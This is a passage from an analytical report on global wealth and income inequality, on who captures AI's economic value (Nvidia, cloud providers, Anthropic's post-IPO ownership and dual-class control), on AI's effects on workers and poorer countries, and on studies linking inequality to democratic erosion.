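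Wealth and income have become more concentrated in many countries, but not in all. Wealth inequality has risen since the early 2000s in about three fifths of the countries that Disslbacher, Morelli and Targa (2026) studied. The richest 1%'s share of income rose between 2000 and 2023 in 47% of economies, home to 68% of the world's people, according to a technical note for the G20 (2025). Most of these countries had access to much the same technology, so laws, taxes and institutions must explain a good part of the difference. This is evidence against the idea that new technology automatically concentrates wealth, although no technology of those years could replace workers as broadly as AI might.

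The labour share of world income has also fallen, from 61% in 1980 to 53% in 2025, according to Gómez-Carrera and colleagues. Some of the fall may come from growth in poorer regions, where the labour share is lower. A fast-growing country with a low labour share pulls the world figure down even if its own share does not change.

All these figures for top shares leave out what governments own. In East Asia, public wealth (government assets minus debts) is worth about 240% of a year's national income. In North America and Oceania it is about −14%, because governments there owe more than they own. A ruling party could therefore control a great deal of capital even if none of its members were among the richest 1%.

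### Gaps between regions

Average income is about €125 a day in North America and Oceania and €10 a day in Sub-Saharan Africa, even after adjustment for local prices. The gap in average wealth is wider, at nearly 17 to 1. East Asia's share of the world's wealth rose from 22% in 1995 to 36% in 2025, while Europe's fell from 26% to 16%.

Gómez-Carrera and colleagues also describe a net flow of income from poorer to richer countries worth around 1% of world GDP a year, about three times as much as development aid. It arises because rich countries borrow cheaply and earn more on what they own abroad. For example, a country that owed foreigners $100 billion at 2% interest and owned $90 billion of foreign companies returning 4% would pay out $2 billion a year and receive $3.6 billion. It would gain $1.6 billion a year despite owing more than it owned abroad.

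The headline figure of "around 1%" of world GDP is possible but towards the high end. *Has the US exorbitant privilege become a rich world privilege?* (Nievas and Sodano, 2025), the research behind it, measures the flow against the GDP of each group of countries. The richest fifth gain about 1% of their own GDP, and poorer countries lose 2–3% of theirs. If the richest fifth produce 60% of world output, their gain is about 0.6% of world GDP and the others' loss is 0.8–1.2%.

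It is debatable how unfair the flow is, because shares in a foreign company are riskier than an American government bond and investors normally expect a higher return for taking more risk. The World Inequality Lab's *Exorbitant Privilege* argues, however, that rich countries do not bear heavy losses in bad times, since they lost about 3% of GDP on their foreign positions in 2008 and made it back in 2009. But one crisis is weak evidence for a general rule.

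Money also moves the other way, largely because migrants send part of their wages home. According to a study reported by the Daily Maverick (2025), net transfers into Sub-Saharan Africa between 1970 and 2025 totalled 64% of the region's 2025 GDP, while the income that left totalled 55%. The two flows roughly cancel in the national accounts, but control depends on who owns the assets, and profits and interest go to those owners while remittances go to families.

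### Why spending gaps narrowed while fortunes grew

*The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, Brookings, February 2026) seems to contradict most of this. Using data on 194 countries and economies from the research firm World Data Lab, it found that the richest 10% of the world's population spent about 40 times as much per person as the poorest half in 2000, about 20 times in 2020 and 18 times in 2025. The poorest half's share of the world's consumption rose from 7% to 12%.

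The main cause was growth in poorer countries, above all China and later India. Average consumption in India was about a sixteenth of the American level in 2000 and is now about an eighth. Inequality within countries changed little on average. The richest tenth's share of spending fell from about 40% to 35% in India but rose from 31% to 33% in the United States.

Spending can become more equal even as wealth becomes less equal. Suppose, for example, that the world consists of one billionaire, ten million workers in a rich country and fifty million in a poor one.

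| | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending of a worker in the poor country | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Spending of a worker in the rich country | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| Ratio between the two workers | 40 | 18 |
| Spending of the billionaire | $10 million | $20 million |
| Wealth of the billionaire, growing 8% a year | $1 billion | $6.8 billion |

The ratio between the workers falls by more than half because the poor country's workers have caught up. The billionaire's spending doubles but has no visible effect on the rich country's average, since $20 million is tiny beside the $450 billion that the country's workers spend. The billionaire's wealth grows almost sevenfold, but nearly all of it stays invested, so a measure of consumption does not include it.

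The *World Inequality Report* agrees with Brookings except within the richest 1%, where the report finds the fastest growth and the Brookings ratio cannot detect it. In the report's figures, the richest 10% received 58% of world income in 2000 and 53% in 2025. The wealth of the poorest half also grew slightly faster than that of the richest 10% as a group, at 3.4% a year against 2.9%.

Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of global inequality now lies within countries. Differences between countries made up about 70% of the total in 2000. Their text projects that gaps within countries will account for more than half by the mid-2030s, but a chart caption puts them above half already. For that to be true, inequality between countries would have to have fallen by more than 57% since 2000 if inequality within countries stayed constant. The ratio between the United States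 and India has only halved, and some of the poorest countries have not caught up at all, so the later date looks more plausible for consumption. For pre-tax income, the change came earlier. The 2022 edition of the *World Inequality Report* attributed about two thirds of global inequality in 2020 to gaps within countries.

In the Big Brother scenario, consumption affects how much people would have to lose in a revolt, and wealth affects what a small group could pay for. The statistics on both are compatible with a world of comfortable consumers and a few enormous fortunes, which is close to what the milder versions of the scenario describe.

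### Disputes about the measurements

Household surveys understate top fortunes because rich people seldom take part, and those who do often underreport what they have. Tax records capture high incomes better, but they miss people who do not file, and changes in tax rules affect them. Verme (2026) merged twelve databases of the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 100 when one person has everything. Estimates for the same country in the same year sometimes differed by as much as 50 points, partly because some databases record income and others consumption. In Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality*, for example, the figures for Vietnam refer to consumption and those for the United States to income. People with high incomes save a larger share of their income, so consumption usually looks more equal, and the comparison understates Vietnam's inequality relative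 to that of the United States.

Trends are more reliable than levels. Disslbacher and colleagues also found large differences between sources, but the direction of change within a country was generally the same across them.

The *World Inequality Report*'s shares for 2025 are forecasts that average the two latest years of data, so they cannot show how the recent jump in AI company valuations affected the largest fortunes. The report's figures for past growth also differ slightly. Its main text gives the poorest half's share of the growth in wealth since 1995 as 1.1%, while *World Inequality Report 2026 Technical Notes for Figures and Tables* (Andreescu, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.3%.

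#### Top incomes in the United States

The best-known dispute is over the share of income that goes to the richest 1% of Americans. *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, found that this share had risen steeply since 1980, and the *World Inequality Report* now puts it at 21% before tax. *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), by Gerald Auten and David Splinter, estimated the pre-tax share at about 14% in 2019 and the share after taxes and transfers at around 9%, the latter little changed since the early 1960s.

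Both teams start from tax returns, which record only about 60% of national income, and they disagree about who gets the rest. A large part of the missing income is business profit that owners never declared. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign most of it to people who declare a lot of business income. Auten and Splinter rely more on random tax audits, which find hidden profits among people who had declared very little. If undeclared profits were 4% of national income, assigning half of them to the richest 1% would add 2 percentage points to that group's share, while assigning a tenth would add only 0.4. The teams also differ over how to treat retirement income and how to divide the benefits of public spending such as schools and defence.

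Piketty, Saez and Zucman reply that Auten and Splinter assign too much hidden income to people outside the top, and that a nearly flat top income share is hard to reconcile with the rise in top wealth. Neither team can observe the hidden income directly, so the size of the increase in the top share remains uncertain. This dispute matters less to the scenario than its fame might suggest. Auten and Splinter's after-tax result shows that American taxes and transfers have offset much of the rise in top incomes, but it does not show that ownership has become more equal.

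#### Pensions and debts

The usual definition of wealth leaves out the right to a state pension. *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality* (2025), by Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin, estimates the present value of the pensions the US government has promised. They make up nearly half the wealth of the poorer 90% of Americans. When these pensions are included, top wealth shares changed little over three decades.

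Counting future state pensions as wealth makes sense for a study of living standards, but less sense for a study of power. A guaranteed pension lets people save less, but they can't sell it, borrow against it or use it to vote at a shareholders' meeting, and Congress can change the amount.

Debts also complicate comparisons of wealth. In January 2026 the charity Oxfam reported that the twelve richest billionaires owned more than the poorest half of humanity. Such comparisons subtract debts from assets, so a newly qualified American doctor with $200,000 in student loans counts as poorer than a farm labourer who owns a bicycle. Suppose that in a group of ten people, eight own $15,000 each and two owe $50,000 each. Together the ten own $20,000, less than one person with $25,000, even though the first eight own $120,000 between them.

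By Gómez-Carrera and colleagues' estimates, it would take far more than the twelve richest people to match the wealth of the poorest half, but no more than about the richest 5,600, who own 3% of the world's wealth. Exchange rates probably explain much of the difference from the twelve-person figure. At purchasing power parity (PPP), a house in rural India counts for several times its value at market exchange rates. The G20 Extraordinary Committee of Independent Experts on Global Inequality (2025) found that average wealth in the poorest half had grown by only $585 since 2000, whereas an annual growth rate of 3.4% and a present average of €6,500 imply a gain of about €3,700. PPP is better for comparing living standards, but market exchange rates are better for comparing power across borders, because computer chips, weapons and foreign companies cost about the same in dollars wherever the buyer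 lives.

Estimates of billionaires' total wealth depend on the method and the date. UBS found 2,919 billionaires with a combined $15.8 trillion in spring 2025. Oxfam, using *Forbes* estimates from late 2025, put the total at $18.3 trillion. Such totals can also grow because more people become billionaires.

### What taxes and transfers change

Governments already narrow income gaps a great deal in some regions. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues compare the average income of the richest 10% with that of the poorest half, before and after redistribution. Both measures include pensions and unemployment benefits as income, so the change comes from taxes and other transfers.

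| Region | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 19 | 10 |
| North America and Oceania | 35 | 18 |
| East Asia | 35 | 28 |
| Russia and Central Asia | 36 | 33 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 40 | 40 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 52 | 48 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 53 | 50 |
| Latin America | 72 | 50 |

Transfers account for more than 90% of the reduction in inequality worldwide, and taxes account for the rest. Taxes pay for the transfers, but most tax systems do little by themselves to reduce inequality, and some increase it.

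The ratios measure income, and a government can halve the income gap without changing who owns companies. Effective tax rates also tend to fall at the very top. According to the World Inequality Lab, billionaires in France and the Netherlands pay almost no income tax relative to their full economic income, largely because they keep profits inside holding companies instead of paying them out to themselves.

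A minimum tax on wealth is meant to close this gap. If the minimum is 2%, a person with $1 billion has to pay at least $20 million a year, so someone who already pays $5 million in income tax owes another $15 million. The World Inequality Lab projects these yields from an annual tax on fortunes above $100 million, which would affect fewer than 100,000 people:

| Tax rate | Yearly revenue | Share of world GDP |
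|---|---|---|
| 2% | $503 billion | 0.45% |
| 3% | $754 billion | 0.67% |
| 5% | $1.3 trillion | 1.11% |

A 2% tax on billionaires alone would raise $200–250 billion from about 3,000 people. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Taxing billionaires* separately reached a similar figure, 0.22% of world GDP in 2025.

The projected revenue rises almost exactly in proportion to the tax rate, which seems to imply that a 5% tax would drive away no more money than a 2% tax. That is optimistic. Twelve OECD countries had a wealth tax in 1990, but only four still had one in 2017. Many of the old taxes exempted favoured assets and applied to much smaller fortunes, so they are an imperfect guide to a tax on centimillionaires, but owners' ability to move their money was a real problem. In 2025 the French National Assembly approved a 2% tax on fortunes above €100 million, but the Senate rejected it.

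Enforcement has improved since most of those taxes ended. Owners used to hide 90–95% of offshore wealth from their tax authorities. Banks began to exchange information automatically in 2016, and by 2022 the untaxed share had fallen to about 27%. Only about 9% of billionaires live outside their country of citizenship, and a country can charge an exit tax on those who leave.

Even a tax that everyone paid might only slow the concentration of wealth. With an additional 2% tax, a fortune that grows 8% a year would still grow 5.8%, well above the 3.4% growth for the poorest half, and the ratio between them would double in about 30 years instead of 16. The additional tax would have to exceed about 4.3% a year to stop the ratio from rising. Even if the largest fortunes kept growing, the $503 billion a year in revenue could pay for a great deal of schooling and health care.

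What a government does with the money also affects who holds power. If owners sell shares to pay the tax and other rich investors buy them, control of companies stays largely within the same class. If the state accepts shares as payment and keeps them, it gains their voting rights. Giving the shares to individual citizens would spread control more widely, unless they soon sold them back.

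## Company and labour data on who receives the value AI creates

The wealth statistics for 2025 are too old to show who gained when AI companies' shares rose in 2026, but company accounts provide some of the missing information. When a customer pays for an AI application, the seller pays the developer of an AI model, the developer rents computers from a data-centre operator, and the operator buys chips. So far, chip companies have earned most of the visible profit. The model developers have high revenue, little or no profit, and very valuable shares.

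### Where the money goes

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI systems run on. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion. About 25 cents of each dollar of sales covered production costs, and 56 cents was profit. Few manufacturers earn close to that, and those that do usually have customers who can't buy from anyone else. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter.

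Data-centre operators come next. The largest are cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet. Amazon's cloud division made about 35 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2025, though much of that business is unrelated to AI. Operators also bear the risk that their chips lose value quickly. At the 30% annual rate in Albrecht's example, chips worth $10 billion would lose $3 billion of their value in a year.

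Operators reduce this risk with long contracts. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. That averages about $16.5 billion a year to Google and $11 billion a year to Amazon, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computers.

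Nvidia's quarterly profit was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for a quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million after a $974 million operating profit the quarter before. Without $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, it would have made a modest operating profit. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting entry, reflecting a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Gulf News reported that its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in about $10 billion in a record quarter while its operating loss grew.

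Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. About $69.8 billion is due within twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑*. If quarterly revenue stayed at its latest level, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over the next year, less than the commitments due in that time. Growth makes the bet reasonable, since revenue rose 1,127% over the year while the cost of computing and infrastructure rose 382%.

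Share prices suggest that investors expect profit to shift along the chain from chipmakers such as Nvidia to AI developers such as Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story about the company's first sale of shares to the public (its IPO), gives Nvidia's market value as $3.6 trillion and Anthropic's as roughly $1.75 trillion after one day of trading. Nvidia was worth about 14 times a year's profit at its latest rate, which is low for a company whose profit has just doubled. Anthropic was worth about 26 times a year's revenue. Nvidia's founder had just stepped down as chief executive, which may have depressed its price. Markets have also been wrong about technology before, but today's profits are still a poor guide to who will collect most of the money in ten years.

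Application makers are harder to assess because many are private companies. They sell a product, such as a coding tool, that sends users' requests to another company's model, and they pay that company for each request. Their profit depends on switching to cheaper models before customers leave for cheaper applications.

Users seem to have done well. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Multiplied by 82 million users and twelve months, this gives a benefit of about $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion that the main developers earned from these products. These answers are rough, and developers' revenue has multiplied since. The benefit is also consumption, so it gives users no ownership.

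### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 made its ownership unusually visible. The table shows the value of the main holdings at the offer price of $83 a share. The figures come from Lichtenberg; Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*; Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*; and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

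| Holder | Approximate value | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Employees (options and other share awards) | $235 billion | None until the awards become shares |
| Amazon | $161 billion | None |
| Google | $147 billion | None |
| Seven founders | $139 billion | 50.1% through one special share, plus their ordinary shares |
| Buyers in the IPO | $93.5 billion | One per share, within a 49.9% limit for all ordinary shares |
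| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | None |

Reports of the company's total value on the same evening differ by almost half a trillion dollars. Cameron gives $1.27 trillion, about what the existing shares were worth at the closing price. The Associated Press gives $1.75 trillion, close to the "fully diluted" figure in CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026), which also counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' options. Counting only existing shares, the founders own about 13% of the company, and Amazon and Google together own 28%.

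Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion the day after the IPO, which puts all seven among the few thousand richest people in the world. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding. The employees' awards are worth more than the founders' stakes combined. The company had about 5,300 employees in September, and Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees now have more than $100 million each. When employees exercise their options, US statisticians count most of the gains as wages, so these fortunes, like chief executives' salaries, can keep the measured labour share higher than it would otherwise be.

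The other owners include several governments and more than 400 venture investors, none with over 5%. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar's fund has invested more than once. MGX, an investment firm set up by Abu Dhabi, had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the first day's close, according to Varghese (2026) in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and data centres, so it stands to gain whichever of the three developers does best.

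Biddle (2026) objects in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that Anthropic wants to keep AI away from repressive governments while taking money from one. Abu Dhabi's government already relies largely on oil revenue. Its stake in Anthropic gives it little say over the company, but provides a second income that does not depend on its citizens' work, which is the condition *The Intelligence Curse* warns about.

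Some ordinary savers have a share too. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest US public pension plans stand to gain from the IPO. Fidelity, which manages retirement savings and mutual funds, joined two of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2025. A teacher whose pension fund owns a little of Anthropic eventually receives some of the profit indirectly, but the fund's managers cast any votes.

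### Control without majority ownership

High revenue, high profit and control over what AI does currently belong to different parties. Nvidia makes high profits but does not decide how Claude answers questions. Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than its founders do but have no voting rights in the company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, describes a special share held by a company that the seven founders own. The share carries no right to profit but has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, so the founders could pass a proposal that every other shareholder opposed. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep an equal say in the special share's vote. A founder with 240 million shares would then have 4.8 million, or less than 0.04% of the company.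 If most of the founders cannot agree, the special share's votes are cast the way the public voted. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic designed this arrangement so that shareholders could not push it to put profit ahead of safety. It is a serious check on the owners, but it also means that at most twelve people, seven founders and five trustees, have the final say over a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and neither its customers nor the public can remove them.

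Of the American companies that went public in 2025, 41% had shares with unequal votes, compared with about 10% of those that went public in the previous 45 years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Investors accept such shares partly because technology companies that have them have done better than comparable stocks.

Contracts can give a supplier influence that its shares do not. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic the machines it runs on, and they and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee. Such sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, against 11% in 2023. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has warned that these companies sell competing models, can see its prices and may put their own computing needs first. A cloud provider with room for only one training run, its own or Anthropic's,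 could decide which model comes out first without having voting rights at Anthropic.

That power has limits, because Amazon would damage a $161 billion investment and lose a customer worth $11 billion a year if it treated Anthropic badly enough to make it fail. Anthropic also spreads its orders among suppliers and is building its own dedicated infrastructure. Mutual dependence describes the present industry better than control by any one firm.

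A chip shortage gives suppliers similar power. If three developers each want 100,000 chips and the supplier has 200,000, the supplier decides who falls behind, even if all three can pay. Nvidia has a stake in the outcome because it bought Anthropic shares alongside the IPO, as did the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on Google's chips, which gives it an alternative. Governments can control access to chips without owning any shares. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so American officials have influenced how much computing Chinese developers can buy. This kind of power fits the state version of the Big Brother scenario better than the owners' version.

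### Falling prices and free models

Competition has so far passed much of the gain from better AI to buyers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A task that cost $1,000 at the start would have cost less than $4 at the end.

Customers mostly want newer models, though, and the price of those falls more slowly. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026 cost Anthropic about $600 million, which reduced its revenue by about 3%, from what would have been $17.6 billion to $17 billion. Competition led the company to lower its prices, but its revenue still grew by 47% in three months. Amazon, Google and MGX each own stakes in developers that compete with one another or with the investor's own products, and an owner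 of two competitors gains little from a price war between them.

Open-weight models are a stronger form of competition. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so the developer cannot later raise the price for users who already have a copy or cut them off. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report by two Republican committee chairs in the US Congress, who found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs regard this as a security risk, but it is good for spreading the profits from AI more widely, because an application maker that can switch to a free model does not have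 to accept whatever price Anthropic or OpenAI sets.

The usual reply is that a free model still needs expensive hardware. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes five chips. Operators usually buy these chips in servers of eight, which cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

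This is correct about owning the hardware, but using it may cost a small business only a few dollars a month, because one server can answer many people at once and dozens of companies rent out access to the same open models at competing prices. Free models do weaken the developers more than the chipmakers, since customers can spend what they save on the model on more computing, and Nvidia is paid for its chips whether or not the model is free. Open models also depend on somebody continuing to spend large sums on training them and giving them away. If Chinese companies stopped, existing copies would keep working but would slowly fall behind newer models.

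Open models make it less likely that only a few companies will have capable AI. They do less to prevent states from abusing it, because a police ministry can download a model as easily as a start-up can.

### What has happened to workers

The US labour share, the portion of output that goes to workers, was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for businesses outside farming began in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI cannot be its main cause. But AI profits are now large enough to affect the figure. Nvidia's profit at its latest rate is about $260 billion a year, or roughly 0.8% of US GDP. If all of it were new income with no matching rise in pay, it alone would lower a labour share of 54% by about 0.4 percentage points.

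AI's effect is much less visible in jobs data. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off around 1.7 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction had created 319,000 jobs above trend, though many of those will end when the buildings are finished.

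Company announcements can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. An executive may blame AI for cuts that weak sales made necessary, and companies don't announce the graduates they decide not to hire. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, looked for these unannounced losses in American payroll records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. But in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that chatbots had changed neither earnings nor hours by more than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks by itself, so the result is reassuring about chatbots but provides almost no evidence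 about current systems.

Within a job, AI often helps the weakest workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the best hardly changed, apparently because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations. If a novice had resolved 2 problems an hour and an expert 3, the gap would have narrowed from 1 to about 0.3.

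AI can also widen the gap between strong and weak performers when people have to judge its advice for themselves. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse, possibly because they asked about harder problems. Neither study measured pay in the wider economy. If AI makes novices more productive, an employer might pay them more, or might hire fewer experts and pay everyone novice wages.

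AI can also narrow gaps in pay while widening gaps in wealth. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, models this with British household data. In the model, AI can reduce wage inequality because it displaces some highly paid workers, but wealth inequality rises because highly paid workers also own more shares and gain from higher returns on capital.

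### Computing power and AI use by country

The United States has by far the most computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 large AI computer systems and found that about 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Private companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The broad ranking is clear, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs.

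The use of AI is less concentrated than its ownership. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of the year, against 14.1% in poorer ones. The gap had grown by nearly a percentage point in six months, though the ratio stayed at about 1.75. Cheap models also affect adoption. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's free chatbot was two to four times as popular in Africa as elsewhere.

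International organisations mostly expect poorer countries to gain from AI but to fall further behind richer ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper, estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Poorer countries have fewer office jobs that AI can speed up, and less of the electricity, internet access and training that it requires. Better preparation would narrow the gap but not close it. *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a United Nations Development Programme report, warned that AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries, but estimated that it could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, found that 100 companies, mostly American or Chinese, paid for 40% of the world's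 corporate research and development. It also found that 118 countries took no part in the main international discussions on governing AI.

These forecasts all assume that poorer countries remain part of the world economy. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) considers what happens if they do not. As AI systems take over decisions on credit, insurance and contracts, they will favour people whose identity and transactions they can check. A market trader who deals in cash has no such records, so the system refuses a loan, the business stays small, and the trader never builds up the records needed to get one. Colonial rulers exploited people for their labour, whereas an automated economy might leave those people out. The paper offers an argument rather than new data. A phone-payment service could also give the same trader a financial history within months. Lechuga López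 and Lara expect wealthy people in poor countries to stay connected, so much of the exclusion would depend on class rather than country.

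## Comparative studies of whether wealth becomes political control

A rich minority could gain control by weakening democracy, or leave it in place and get its way through donations and lobbying. Comparisons between countries show how often democracies weaken when inequality is high, and studies of particular laws and elections show how much influence money has in working democracies.

### Inequality and democratic erosion

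Elected presidents and prime ministers now threaten democracy more often than military coups do. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 92 countries between 1995 and 2020 to find out which democracies face the greatest risk. They define democratic erosion as a leader's escape from both the limits imposed by courts and legislatures and those imposed by voters, journalists and independent organisations. They count a country as eroding if at least one measure of each kind of limit fell clearly within five years because of the leader's own pursuit of power. The measures come from expert surveys by V-Dem, a research project on democracy. Rau and Stokes found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, including Venezuela, India and the United States.

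Their simplest model predicts erosion from the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and transfers. The predicted risk that a country is eroding in a given year is 4% at Sweden's level of inequality (a Gini of 26.4), 8.4% at that of the United States (38.4), and 31% at that of South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. Each extra Gini point multiplies the odds of erosion by about 1.07, so the 12-point difference between Sweden and the United States multiplies them by about 2.2.

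These percentages give the chance of being in a period of erosion, not of entering one. Such periods last nine years on average, so a risk of 8.4% means that a new one begins in roughly 1% of years. Erosion usually stops short of dictatorship. Of the 22 countries, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by 2020, according to the data set that Rau and Stokes use.

The result held in more than 100 versions of the model. Rau and Stokes tried four sources of Gini data, removed each case of erosion in turn, and controlled for average income, the age of the democracy and political polarisation. Older democracies were no less likely to erode than young ones. When Rau and Stokes replaced the Gini coefficient with the shares held by the richest, the top 1%'s share of wealth predicted erosion slightly better than any other measure.

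Rau and Stokes write that inequality, average income and the year are enough to predict erosion correctly 80% of the time. This means that, given one eroding country and one that is not eroding, the model gives the eroding one the higher risk in four cases out of five. The result is less impressive than it sounds. A forecaster who always said "no erosion" would be right 91% of the time, because only 9% of the observations are years of erosion.

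An association across countries cannot show that inequality causes erosion. South Africa, for example, also differs from Sweden in its colonial history, its ethnic divisions and much else. A blog post, *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, dismisses the finding as purely correlational for similar reasons, but leaves out the best reply. Rau and Stokes also compare each country only with itself in other years, so that permanent national differences cannot explain the result, and inequality still predicted erosion. However, the 70 countries that never eroded contribute nothing to this test, and it cannot rule out causes that change over time, such as a debt crisis that widens income gaps and discredits the established parties.

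Other similar studies have found no clear effect. In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, Ansell and Samuels (2018) followed more than 100 countries from 1960 onwards, using three scores for the quality of democracy and separate measures of inequality in income, wealth and land. In one typical result, a rise of ten Gini points is associated with a fall of 0.2 points on a 21-point scale of democracy, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective*, Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025) tested Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that democracy does best at middling levels of inequality, and also found no clear net effect.

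These results are weaker evidence against a link than they appear. Inequality changes slowly within a country, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect this way. Ansell and Samuels also report, in their appendix, a small negative effect of income inequality in richer countries, where their theory gives no reason to expect one. Their scores measure gradual changes in the quality of democracy, whereas Rau and Stokes look specifically for leaders who grab power.

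A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. Schechtl (2025) compared the fifty US states, which share a constitution and a national economy, and found that scores for democracy fell in states where wealth inequality rose. The association was strongest for the share of wealth held by the very richest, down to the top 0.01%. Where wealth inequality was rising, growing Republican strength in a state's legislature was associated with lower scores, so party strategy may explain part of the pattern.

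High inequality is probably a warning sign for democratic erosion, but nobody has established how much of the risk it causes. There is also little evidence that the rich are the ones who take over. Rau and Stokes argue that inequality leaves voters resentful and divided, and that an ambitious leader exploits this by attacking courts and parliaments as corrupt. Some of these leaders then take from the rich. Incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, who both weakened democracy. This path leads towards the state version of the Big Brother scenario rather than the owners' version.

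### Why inequality affects transitions and breakdowns differently

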